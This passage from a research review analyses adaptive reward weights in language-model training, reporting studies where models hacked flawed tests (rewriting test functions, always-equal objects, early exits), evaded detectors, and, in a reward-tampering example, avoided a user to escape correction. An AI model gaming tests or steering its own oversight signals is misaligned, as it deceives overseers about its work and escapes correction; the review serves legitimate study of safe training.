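Method C worked about as well as the fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that designers do not have to tune the weight. Dropping the hacking features accounts for most of the improvement, since Method A alone achieved 88% of Method C's reduction in the gap.

All of this relies on the detector, which scores a hacked response higher than a clean one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking. Beigi and colleagues write that the multiplier guarantees hacking stays below the ceiling once training converges, but the guarantee covers only the hacking that the detector measures. If the detector missed a fifth of the hacking, the true level would settle a quarter above the ceiling, as in the robot example. The missed share could also grow, because training favours hacks that the detector misses.

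The gap in the table does not depend on the detector, so the fall in the gap shows that the model did not merely replace detected hacks with undetected ones. This is good evidence for the kinds of hacking in the labelled examples, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers much less protection against unanticipated hacks.

### Does suppressed hacking return?

An adaptive penalty weakens when measured hacking falls. How much this matters depends on whether training has removed the hacking or only made it unrewarding. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this question, although neither used a multiplier.

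In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems with a flawed set of tests. A program could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, exiting before a test could fail, or changing the test configuration. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on a complete set. In the main model, which has 14 billion parameters, the hacking rate reached 25% after about 164 training steps.

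At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps of this training, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, about seven times as fast as the first time.

The model's answers to questions also showed that it still knew how to hack after the correct reward had stopped it from doing so. Throughout the experiment, the researchers showed it hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of cases in which it answered all three well stayed at about 73% under the correct reward. It dropped towards 15%, the level of an honest model, only when they trained a copy on random rewards. The comparison of 22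 steps with 164 may overstate the effect of earlier hacking, because the second exposure began with a model that had trained for much longer. A control model trained for equally long on correct rewards alone would show how much of the speed came from earlier hacking.

Other copies trained on tests with two of the three loopholes closed. Their hacking moved to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all their hacks. If a detector recognised only two of three exploits, the model would probably switch to the third in a similar way, and the measured cost would fall.

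Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed models returning to hacking even though the reward had not changed. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. In the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones too. They went back to solving the problems until about step 25, then started rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

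Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward for correct solutions. Phi kept solving easier problems properly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

Adding a fixed-coefficient penalty based on internal activity associated with taking shortcuts reduced Phi's final hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and Llama's from 78.9% to 15.1%. Phi's 24.9% rate was with a coefficient of 2. With a coefficient of 1, it still hacked in 84% of cases, and values above 2 brought little further improvement.

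Applying these results to multipliers is an inference. Hacking can return quickly once it raises the total reward again, and halving a penalty can be enough for it to do so. A multiplier that falls after a period of good behaviour could therefore bring back a hack that the model has already learned. But Wu and Tang compared separate runs with constant coefficients rather than lowering the penalty during a run. Beigi and colleagues changed the whole reward at once, whereas a multiplier moves gradually and rises again if detected hacking increases.

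An accurate signal would probably lead to only a temporary breach. Its length would depend on how fast λ rises compared with how fast the hack returns, which took 22 steps in the programming experiment. An inaccurate signal is more worrying because the hack may return in a form that the detector misses. Measured hacking then stays low, λ does not rise, and the breach can last for the rest of training. Researchers could test both predictions by repeating the reward-switching experiment with a multiplier, once with a detector for all three loopholes and once with a detector for only two.

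## What goes wrong when weights are computed from reward statistics?

A multiplier depends on how a measured cost compares with a limit that a person chose. Many methods for training language models have no such limit and compute their weights from the rewards, for example from how widely the rewards vary in the current batch. The most common weight of this kind is easy to overlook because it is built into the training algorithm and nobody designed it as a weight.

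### The hidden weight in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a standard algorithm for training language models to reason. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the answers. If R_i is the total reward of answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

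Dividing every reward in the group by the standard deviation σ is the same as multiplying it by 1/σ. This factor depends on the policy's own results and changes from prompt to prompt, so it is an adaptive weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers a prompt eight times. If four answers are correct, σ is 0.5 and the factor is 2. If only one is correct, σ is about 0.33 and the factor is about 3.

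When there are several rewards, the division scales all of them by the same factor within a group, so each reward's influence depends on how much it varied before the division. That would be true without the division too. But the division also stretches small differences in one group to the same size as large differences in another.

### The reward that varies most has the most influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measured a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards, they prove that this correlation is

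(standard deviation of the reward) / (standard deviation of the total).

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward, even if the designer considers them equally important.

The remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the sum becomes 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each reward now has an adaptive weight equal to one divided by its standard deviation.

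Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward compared the translation with a reference, and the other measured its readability. The readability formula penalised difficult Japanese words, so under GRPO the model first avoided those words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. The next table gives the average scores. The last column shows results from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each translation with one from the untrained model.

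| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

This is reward hacking, but dividing by σ did not cause it. The readability reward dominated because it varied more. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ, also lost accuracy. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs and 71% of the Dr. GRPO model's were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% when the rewards were normalised separately.

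The loophole was in the readability score. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that was not Chinese, the share of such outputs under GRPO fell to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of cases, close to the 74.0% for separate normalisation. The unequal influence of the two rewards determined how strongly training pushed the model to exploit the loophole. Rescaling the rewards with fixed means and standard deviations, measured once before training, also prevented the hacking, so the weights didn't need to adapt.

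### Separate normalisation loses less information but amplifies noise

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at nearly the same method from a different problem. Suppose a model gives two answers, each of which can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the first answer earns nothing, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the second earns 1 point or 2. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large for 2 points as for 1. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

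In mathematics training with a length limit, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers short. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, GRPO without the division by σ matched GDPO's correctness, but its format reward failed to converge.

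GRPO loses detail in the training signal here, and the policy gains nothing from this. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for a different problem, in which one objective is much easier than the others and the model often concentrates on it whatever weights the designer assigns. But a length reward that counts words correctly has no loophole to exploit. A model that writes short, wrong answers is neglecting correctness, and the sum of the rewards may favour that. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold, for example by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

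Normalising each reward separately can also amplify noise, because a reward gets the largest weight when it contains the least information. He and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the policy has almost mastered one reward, whose scores vary by only 0.05 for no meaningful reason. Normalisation stretches this variation to about 1.4, close to the 1.7 produced by a real difference in the other reward, and the noise reverses the ranking of two answers.

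### A prediction reward that took over training

The most dramatic failure involves a reward so small that it should hardly have mattered. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July preprint, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which minds try to minimise surprise: why doesn't such a mind stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

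The main environment was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, which gives it little to learn from while it still fails most of the time. Wang therefore added a reward for predicting the next observation, such as where the agent would be and whether it would see any objects. A fixed rule scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and the extra reward was

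λ × (score at this step − score at the previous step),

with λ usually 0.1. (This λ is a fixed coefficient, not a multiplier.) Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the last score minus the first. The extra reward can therefore add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, or 1% of the reward for success.

GRPO removes this protection when every attempt in a group fails. Let s_i be the sum of the score changes in attempt i. Every attempt has the same task reward C, so the totals are C + λs_i. Their mean is C + λ × (mean of s), and their standard deviation is λσ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of s. The advantage is therefore

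A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − mean of s) / σ_s.

The coefficient has cancelled. The table shows four failed attempts with a task reward of 0.

| s | Total reward at λ = 0.1 | Total reward at λ = 0.01 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | +0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | +1.34 |

Reducing the coefficient tenfold changes nothing. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 10, the standard deviation at λ = 0.1 would have risen from 0.022 to 4.3, and the advantages of the three failures would have differed by less than 0.01. The hidden weight on prediction is therefore almost 200 times as large in a group with no success as in a group with one.

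The effect is even stronger in Wang's code, which normalises over all the steps of the four attempts together, up to 200 values, instead of over four totals. With four values, none can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, but with 200, one can be about 14 away. The code also uses the reward at each step, so the effect occurs even though the changes cancel over an episode.

This starts a feedback loop. Agents that stay in familiar places predict better but complete fewer tasks. More groups then consist entirely of failures, and in those groups prediction almost entirely determines which behavior is reinforced. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 allowed steps and never completing a task. Wang tracked the share of groups with no success in one run, and it rose to 100%.

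### Separating exploitation from noise in the dark-room study

Wang registered predictions in advance and carried out 74 training runs. Eleven runs kept the prediction reward and GRPO's ordinary normalisation throughout in an environment where the agent could otherwise learn, and all eleven collapsed. They covered three Qwen3 model sizes, several group sizes and coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in groups of failures ranged from 7.2 to 9.1 and showed no trend across the three coefficients, as expected from the algebra. In a third, synthetic environment, where agents rarely succeeded anyway, training stalled instead of collapsing.

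The next table compares runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 ALFWorld games.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 42.9% |
| Yes | Ordinary | 0.7% |
| Yes | No division by σ | 52.9% |
| No | No division by σ | 57.9% |
| Yes | Ordinary, but groups with no success dropped | 40.7% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and so did dropping the groups in which the division causes it. With either fix, agents did no better than agents trained without the prediction reward, so the reward had no measurable benefit. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 60.4% without the prediction reward, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% when Wang kept the reward but removed the division. The fix has to come early. In one run, Wang removed the division 70 steps after the collapse, and the agent still never succeeded.

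Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, only partly fixed the problem. With the prediction part capped at λ, two runs succeeded in 27.9% and 32.1% of games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching runs without the prediction reward. Separate normalisation also scales a small reward up to full size, and the cap only limits the effect of this scaling.

To test whether the agents were exploiting the reward or only being harmed by noise, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied just as much but that the agent could not influence. Success during training ended at 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any extra reward, so amplified noise alone can do a lot of damage. But success never fell to zero and stayed there in the run with noise, as it did in the runs with a reward that the agent could raise. The permanent collapse is therefore probably exploitation,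 with the agents obtaining nearly all the reward that still distinguished one attempt from another and giving up the task. However, two other rewards that the agent could influence, and that kept varying within groups, did not cause a collapse, so being open to exploitation isn't sufficient.

The larger weight could arise without the agents planning for it. All attempts in a group share the same σ, so no attempt gets extra advantage from making the whole group fail. Once failures are common, each update favours better prediction at the current weight, and the larger weight follows as a side effect.

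The algebra is certain, but the practical evidence comes from a preprint by a single author. It covers one family of models, one agent framework and one design of prediction reward, with about a quarter of the usual training. Most of the runs that isolate the mechanism, including the one with random rewards, used a single random seed. A small penalty for invalid actions also varied within the groups, and Wang did not record how much of the spread came from each source. The case against the prediction reward therefore depends on a comparison with runs that had the same penalty but no prediction reward, and did not collapse.

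An agent may end up in a dark room even without an adaptive weight. Wang also trained agents to reproduce the correct predictions as ordinary text, with no reward for doing so. At 8 billion parameters, two of three such runs ended in permanent failure as well.

### Weights that follow learning progress

The methods so far adjust for how much a reward varies. Others are meant to measure how much the model still has to learn. SAW, from He and colleagues, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), divided by the sum of the coefficients for all rewards.

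For a reward that is 1 on success and 0 on failure, the formula depends only on the success rate p. The mean is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squares is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The coefficient of variation is therefore

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p).

The coefficient is √49 = 7 at a success rate of 2%, 1 at 50%, and about 0.23 at 95%. Suppose a second objective stays at 50%. As the first improves from 2% to 95%, its share of the weight falls from 88% to 19%. If it then slips back to 80%, its coefficient roughly doubles to 0.5 and its share rises to 33%. So when an objective is neglected, the rule raises its weight, much as a multiplier does.

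In a batch of 512 answers, a single success gives an objective a coefficient of √511, or about 23, and nearly all the weight. With no successes, the standard deviation is zero, and so is the weight. This does little immediate harm, since a reward that is the same for every answer gives the model nothing to learn from at any weight. But a multiplier would keep rising and make the failure visible, whereas SAW's weight is zero whether the model always meets the objective or no longer meets it at all.

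The coefficient also depends on where the reward's scale starts, because SAW subtracts the lowest possible reward to make the mean positive. A reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a coefficient of 1/3 if its scale starts at −3 and 1 if it starts at −1. In the tool-calling experiment, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so part of the shift towards format may come from the difference in scales. He and colleagues acknowledge that the offset compresses the coefficients but report that it did not change which reward ranked higher.

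SAW's gains are mostly small. On a tool-calling test, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. With GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points. On a summarisation task, it raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. SAW's main practical advantage is speed. It adds less than 3% to the time per step, whereas a method by Lu and colleagues that computes a separate gradient for each objective adds about 160% to 190%.

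### Weighting by the room left for improvement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a different group from the author of the dark-room study, measure directly how far each reward is from its maximum. If s is the batch average on a scale from the lowest possible reward (0) to the highest (1), the weight on each separately normalised reward is

designer's weight × (1 − s)^γ.

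The exponent γ sets the strength of the adjustment, and γ = 0 gives GDPO. For a 0/1 reward, s is the success rate. The table compares the two rules without the designer's weights or the division by the total.

| Success rate | SAW | Remaining room, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 7 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ less than they appear to in the table when SAW works on raw rewards, as it does with GRPO. In that case, a reward's influence is its weight times its standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward, this is √((1 − p)/p) × √(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p, which equals the remaining room when p is measured over the batch. SAW's very large weights on rare successes take full effect only with GDPO, which has already equalised the standard deviations.

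The adjustment can change whether an answer is reinforced or discouraged. Suppose format is at 95% and correctness at 50%, and an answer is better than average in format but worse in correctness, with the format advantage twice as large. GDPO reinforces this answer. Correctness has ten times as much room for improvement, so with the adjustment the combined advantage becomes negative once 10^γ exceeds 2, at γ ≈ 0.30.

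In one experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer correctly and briefly. An answer earned the full length reward up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and progressively less beyond that. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
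| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW (with GDPO) | 47.4% | 855 |
| Remaining room, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO shortened answers to less than half the length the reward allowed and lost 5 points of accuracy. The hidden weight may explain this. If three answers in a group of four are within 1,024 tokens and the fourth is 10 tokens over, the fourth loses only 0.0001 of its length reward. After normalisation its length advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had lost the whole reward. Training therefore keeps favouring shorter answers long after the model has learned to be brief. The two progress-based rules reduce that pressure. GDPO's result is neglect of accuracy rather than exploitation, because the length reward measured length correctly and the model did not game it.

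The GRPO run in the table also had a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it isn't directly comparable with the other runs. Wang and colleagues trained each method two or three times, and the gap between SAW and their own rule is about as large as the variation between runs. In other experiments, their rule was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, by up to 5 points. But in 10 of the 15, more of its answers exceeded the length limit, though never more than 1.7%. On programming problems, their rule raised the share of tests passed in three of four collections and lowered it in the fourth.

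The rule doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it has mastered. Wang and colleagues show that when objectives conflict, an update can worsen performance on one the model has already mastered. A score below the maximum also can't always be improved. If the best achievable score is 60%, the rule still counts the other 40% as something to learn.

Errors in the reward also affect the weights. Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for 30% of answers, regardless of their length. If the true average is 0.95, the measured average drops to 0.67, and the apparent room for improvement grows from 0.05 to 0.33, so the faulty reward gets too much weight. This is the opposite of what happens with a cost signal that misses some costs, which makes the multiplier too small.

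Even so, the rule lost only 2.1 to 2.7 points of correctness, depending on γ, and SAW lost 2.3. GDPO lost 5.9, and DVAO, which sets weights by the variance of the rewards, lost 10.2, almost everything it had gained from training. Each figure comes from one run. The model had no useful way to influence which answers lost their reward, so noise caused these losses.

### Weights that follow a target

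Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the designer set a target for each reward in *JudgePanel*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two responses by writing out a discussion among several evaluators. Four rewards covered the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether the discussion was worth having, and the format. The format reward levelled off after about 50 steps, while the others were still improving.

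Their rule first computes a proposed weight,

w × (1 + α × (target − average reward)),

and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. The new weight is a mixture of the old weight and the proposed one. The factor α is larger when the reward is below its target, so weights rise faster than they fall. For instance, with α = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.2 and a mixture that is nine-tenths old weight, the weight grows by 1% per update and doubles in about 70.

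This rule is the closest of the progress-based rules to a multiplier, because a person chooses its target and it accumulates past shortfalls. It also has a multiplier's problem with unreachable targets, which drive the weight to its maximum and hold it there. Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. Their model reached 74.5% on JudgeBench, a test for such judges, while the best of twelve other models reached 67.1%. The comparison with other models is weak evidence about the weights, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

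None of these experiments shows a policy exploiting a progress-based weight, but they were not designed to look for this. The rules also come with no game-theoretic bound on how much a policy could gain by influencing them.

### Which weights survive normalisation?

The cancellation in the dark-room study applies to any factor that multiplies every reward in a group. If every reward is multiplied by c, so are the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean, and c cancels when the difference is divided by the standard deviation. He and colleagues therefore leave the overall scale of SAW's weights unadjusted for GRPO.

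It is a problem for one of the methods of Lu and colleagues, which uses hypervolume. Each saved version of the model is a point whose coordinates are its scores for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The hypervolume is the volume of the region in which at least one version so far is as good or better on every score. When a new version enlarges this region by ΔHV, the next batch of rewards is multiplied by

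0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV),

which is 0.5 if there is no improvement and approaches 2 for a large one. The designer's weights on the three objectives stay fixed.

Every reward in the batch gets the same factor, so under GRPO with the usual division by σ the factor has no effect. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this or make clear whether their GRPO runs used the division. They report that, with weights favouring accuracy, the method raised GRPO's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens. With weights favouring efficiency, answers became longer, from 650 to 731 tokens. If the runs did divide by σ, the two methods were identical and these differences are due to chance.

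The factor does remain in REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler algorithms without the division, where it acts much like a learning rate that rises after progress. With REINFORCE and weights favouring accuracy, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and answers were slightly shorter and clearer. But REINFORCE runs with the same settings varied so much that Lu and colleagues repeated each configuration three times and reported the run that converged fastest. The method also didn't consistently speed up training. It needed slightly fewer steps with GRPO and slightly more with REINFORCE and RLOO.

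The same algebra limits what a Lagrange multiplier can do under GRPO. Suppose the total reward is r − λc, where r is the task reward and c the cost, and every answer in a group has the same task reward. The advantage is then

−(c_i − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

for every λ above zero. Lowering λ from 2 to 0.01 does not make the penalty any lighter in that group. If λ reaches exactly zero, the penalty disappears at once. The size of λ matters only in groups where both the task reward and the cost vary, and these become rarer as the model masters the task. A policy trained this way would gain less from a falling multiplier than the penalised reward suggests, until the multiplier reaches zero.

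## Does training give the policy a reason to steer its own weights?

Standard training does not give the policy a reason to steer its own reward weights. The policy update treats the weight λ as a fixed number, so it never attributes the penalty in later rounds to the action that led to it. But some additions to the training procedure, such as selecting the best of many parallel runs, can bring the incentive back.

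### The missing term in the policy gradient

*Position* (2025), which argues for using constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, notes that each policy step is the same as a gradient step on an ordinary penalised objective, with the current multiplier as the penalty coefficient.

Looking one round ahead shows what this leaves out. Let θ₁ be the policy's parameters in this round and θ₂ those in the next. As long as λ stays above zero, the next multiplier is λ₂ = λ₁ + αg(θ₁), and the next round's Lagrangian is J_r(θ₂) − λ₂g(θ₂). This round's policy affects that value through λ₂, and differentiating along this path gives

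−α g(θ₂) ∇g(θ₁).

Here ∇g(θ₁) is the direction in which this round's cost rises fastest. If the next round's policy will exceed the limit, g(θ₂) is positive and the term pushes this round's cost down, because a lower cost now leads to a smaller λ, which reduces the penalty for the coming violation. If the next policy will stay under the limit, the term pushes this round's cost up, because the Lagrangian adds λ for every unit of cost below the limit and a higher λ increases that bonus.

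SafePO and OmniSafe leave that credit out of the policy's objective. The omission is harmless while λ is constant, but it would matter to a learner that could change λ. If costs cannot be negative, a learner that receives only reward minus λ times cost always gains from a lower λ, so it would never have a reason to violate the constraint now in order to raise λ. The table shows how much one unit less cost in this round would add to the next round's score, using SafePO's step size of 0.035 and limit of 25.

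| Cost in the next round | Gain in the Lagrangian | Gain in reward minus λ × cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.875 | +1.75 |
| 25 | 0 | +0.875 |
| 20 | −0.175 | +0.70 |

When a method recomputes its reward weights from each batch, the missing term, which accounts for the policy's effect on the weights, acts within the same round. Leaving it out can protect training. SAW, for example, sets each weight to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. Multiplying this weight by the mean reward gives the standard deviation, which for a 0/1 reward is largest at a 50% success rate. If training included the missing term, the policy would therefore maximize this weighted reward, before division by the total weight, by failing half the time. When the weight is held fixed, a higher success rate always increases the weighted reward.

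### One step of foresight would steady training

The same term appears in research on games between learners. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call a learner naive if it treats the other player as a static part of the environment. Their method, LOLA, adds a term for the effect of a player's behaviour on the other player's next update. A multiplier can be treated as the opponent, since it is updated to lower the Lagrangian while the policy is updated to raise it. Substituting the multiplier's update into their formula gives −αg∇g, which is the term above when the policy is nearly the same in both rounds.

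This is also the gradient of −(α/2)g², a quadratic penalty for missing the limit in either direction. Stooke and colleagues showed that such a penalty damps the oscillations. A policy that looked exactly one step ahead would therefore tend to settle near the limit, as the designers want.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes using foresight to anticipate the other player's step from using it to shape that step. OmniSafe's policy update already anticipates the step in λ, because it uses the value just computed from the latest batch, but it doesn't shape that step. The two-policy example with simultaneous steps of 0.1, where the solution is an even mixture at λ = 1/2, shows the difference.

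| Policy update | Average change in distance from the solution, per update |
|---|---|
| Uses the old λ | grows by 2% |
| Uses the new λ | none |
| Uses the new λ and adds the shaping term | shrinks by 2% |

Exploiting the other learner takes more foresight than this. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained a player called M-FOS on its total reward over 100 updates of its opponent. They tested it on matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 and the other loses 1 in every round, so neither should come out ahead on average. Against a naive gradient learner, M-FOS averaged 0.20 and LOLA 0.02. LOLA gradually approached the equilibrium, while M-FOS kept its opponent's strategy moving in a cycle and stayed one step ahead of it.

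A Lagrange multiplier is also a naive gradient learner, and a very predictable one, so the M-FOS result is a reason for concern. But M-FOS had access to its opponent's policy and was trained against many fresh opponents, and the policy in an ordinary primal-dual run has neither advantage.

### How credit could reach later weights

The simplest way to restore the incentive is to update λ during an episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and λ changes after every 100. Avoiding a cost at step 50 lowers λ for the last 900 steps, so later costs reduce the episode's return less. Policy-gradient training would therefore reinforce the action partly for its effect on λ, even if no gradient flows through λ and the policy never observes it.

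If λ changes only between updates, the policy can learn to steer it only if credit spans those updates. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) set up this kind of credit assignment for language models. They trained a two-billion-parameter model to play repeated games against another model that was also learning. The opponent updated after every 20-round game, while the first model updated only after five games, on its total reward. The first model's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. It learned to guide its opponent into exploitable behaviour in three competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other.

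If the first model had updated after each game on that game's reward alone, the running count might have helped it predict its opponent, but training would not have rewarded it for changing the opponent's later behaviour. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the usual algorithms for training language models treat each response as a separate episode with immediate reward. Under these algorithms, a response earns no credit for its effect on λ in later batches.

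### Tests for hidden incentives

The incentive can also return while the policy's own update stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with two small tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with the following rewards.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
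|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Because the discount factor is zero, the agent should maximise only present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating resembles complying now to get a lower λ later.

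The policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE passed when used alone. Agents often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This selection took future rewards into account, even though each agent's own update still ignored them. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

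One of the two mechanisms the researchers identified is that an outer loop can select on results over a longer period than the inner learner considers. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last T steps. Agents then failed only when T was greater than 1.

The other mechanism is a correlation between cooperating and being in a good situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, so cooperation tends to occur in good situations and looks better than it is. This may explain why population-based training caused failures even when it selected after every step. The correlation also caused failures in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and has no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, but this required an unusual start,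 with one artificial memory of defection and a cooperative first state. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

In the second test, a supervised learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step by removing its randomness. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, but adding population-based training again led to many failures.

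The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours doing so. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent settled on cooperation. With only ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

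Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping suits this setting poorly because the copies of the environment become different enough to require different behaviour. The extra change in users appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak learner may pass a test for this effect that a stronger one would fail.

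The tests did not include a multiplier, but the same selection could act on one. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with its own multiplier λ, and regularly copies those with the highest return. A policy that complied earlier now has a low λ, which leaves it freer to take profitable risks. Selection may therefore favour early compliance followed by violation. Sharing one λ across all 20 policies would remove this advantage.

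### A policy that takes λ as an input

For problems like the patrol task, where no fixed λ singles out a good policy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning, which gives the policy λ as an extra input. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed while λ still rises and falls with the agent's behaviour. The agent keeps switching between policies that each fail the task, but their average over time satisfies every requirement. The theorem guarantees a return close to the optimum if the agent uses the best policy for each λ and the step size for updating λ is small.

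Adapting the reward weight λ during training seems to give the policy a reason to steer it. Formally, λ becomes part of the environment's state, and its next value depends on what the agent does. An ordinary algorithm that maximised long-run reward in this environment could therefore plan its effect on λ.

The training procedure gives the policy no incentive to steer the multiplier λ, which sets its reward weights. The procedure samples a value of λ, computes the rewards from it and never runs the multiplier's updates, so no action can change λ. The policy sees λ and learns what to do at each value, but not how to reach a more favourable one. λ starts responding to the policy's actions only after training, when the policy has stopped learning.

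The protection would disappear if someone kept training the policy during use and scored it on returns that span several updates of λ. The policy would then observe λ, affect it and receive credit for the effect. The reward in this method also keeps the part that the libraries drop, so the policy could even gain by falling short of a requirement now and exceeding it later.

### Optimising the current reward

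According to a more general argument, an agent has no motive to alter its later rewards if it judges every plan by its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, and sets out the conditions under which it holds. In its example, an agent on a grid can collect rocks or diamonds. The reward at first wrongly favours rocks, but is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on them. Three kinds of agent behave differently in this setup.

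| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will observe | Changes the settings so that both objects pay, and collects both |
| By its current reward, knowing that a new reward would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward, ignoring any later change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

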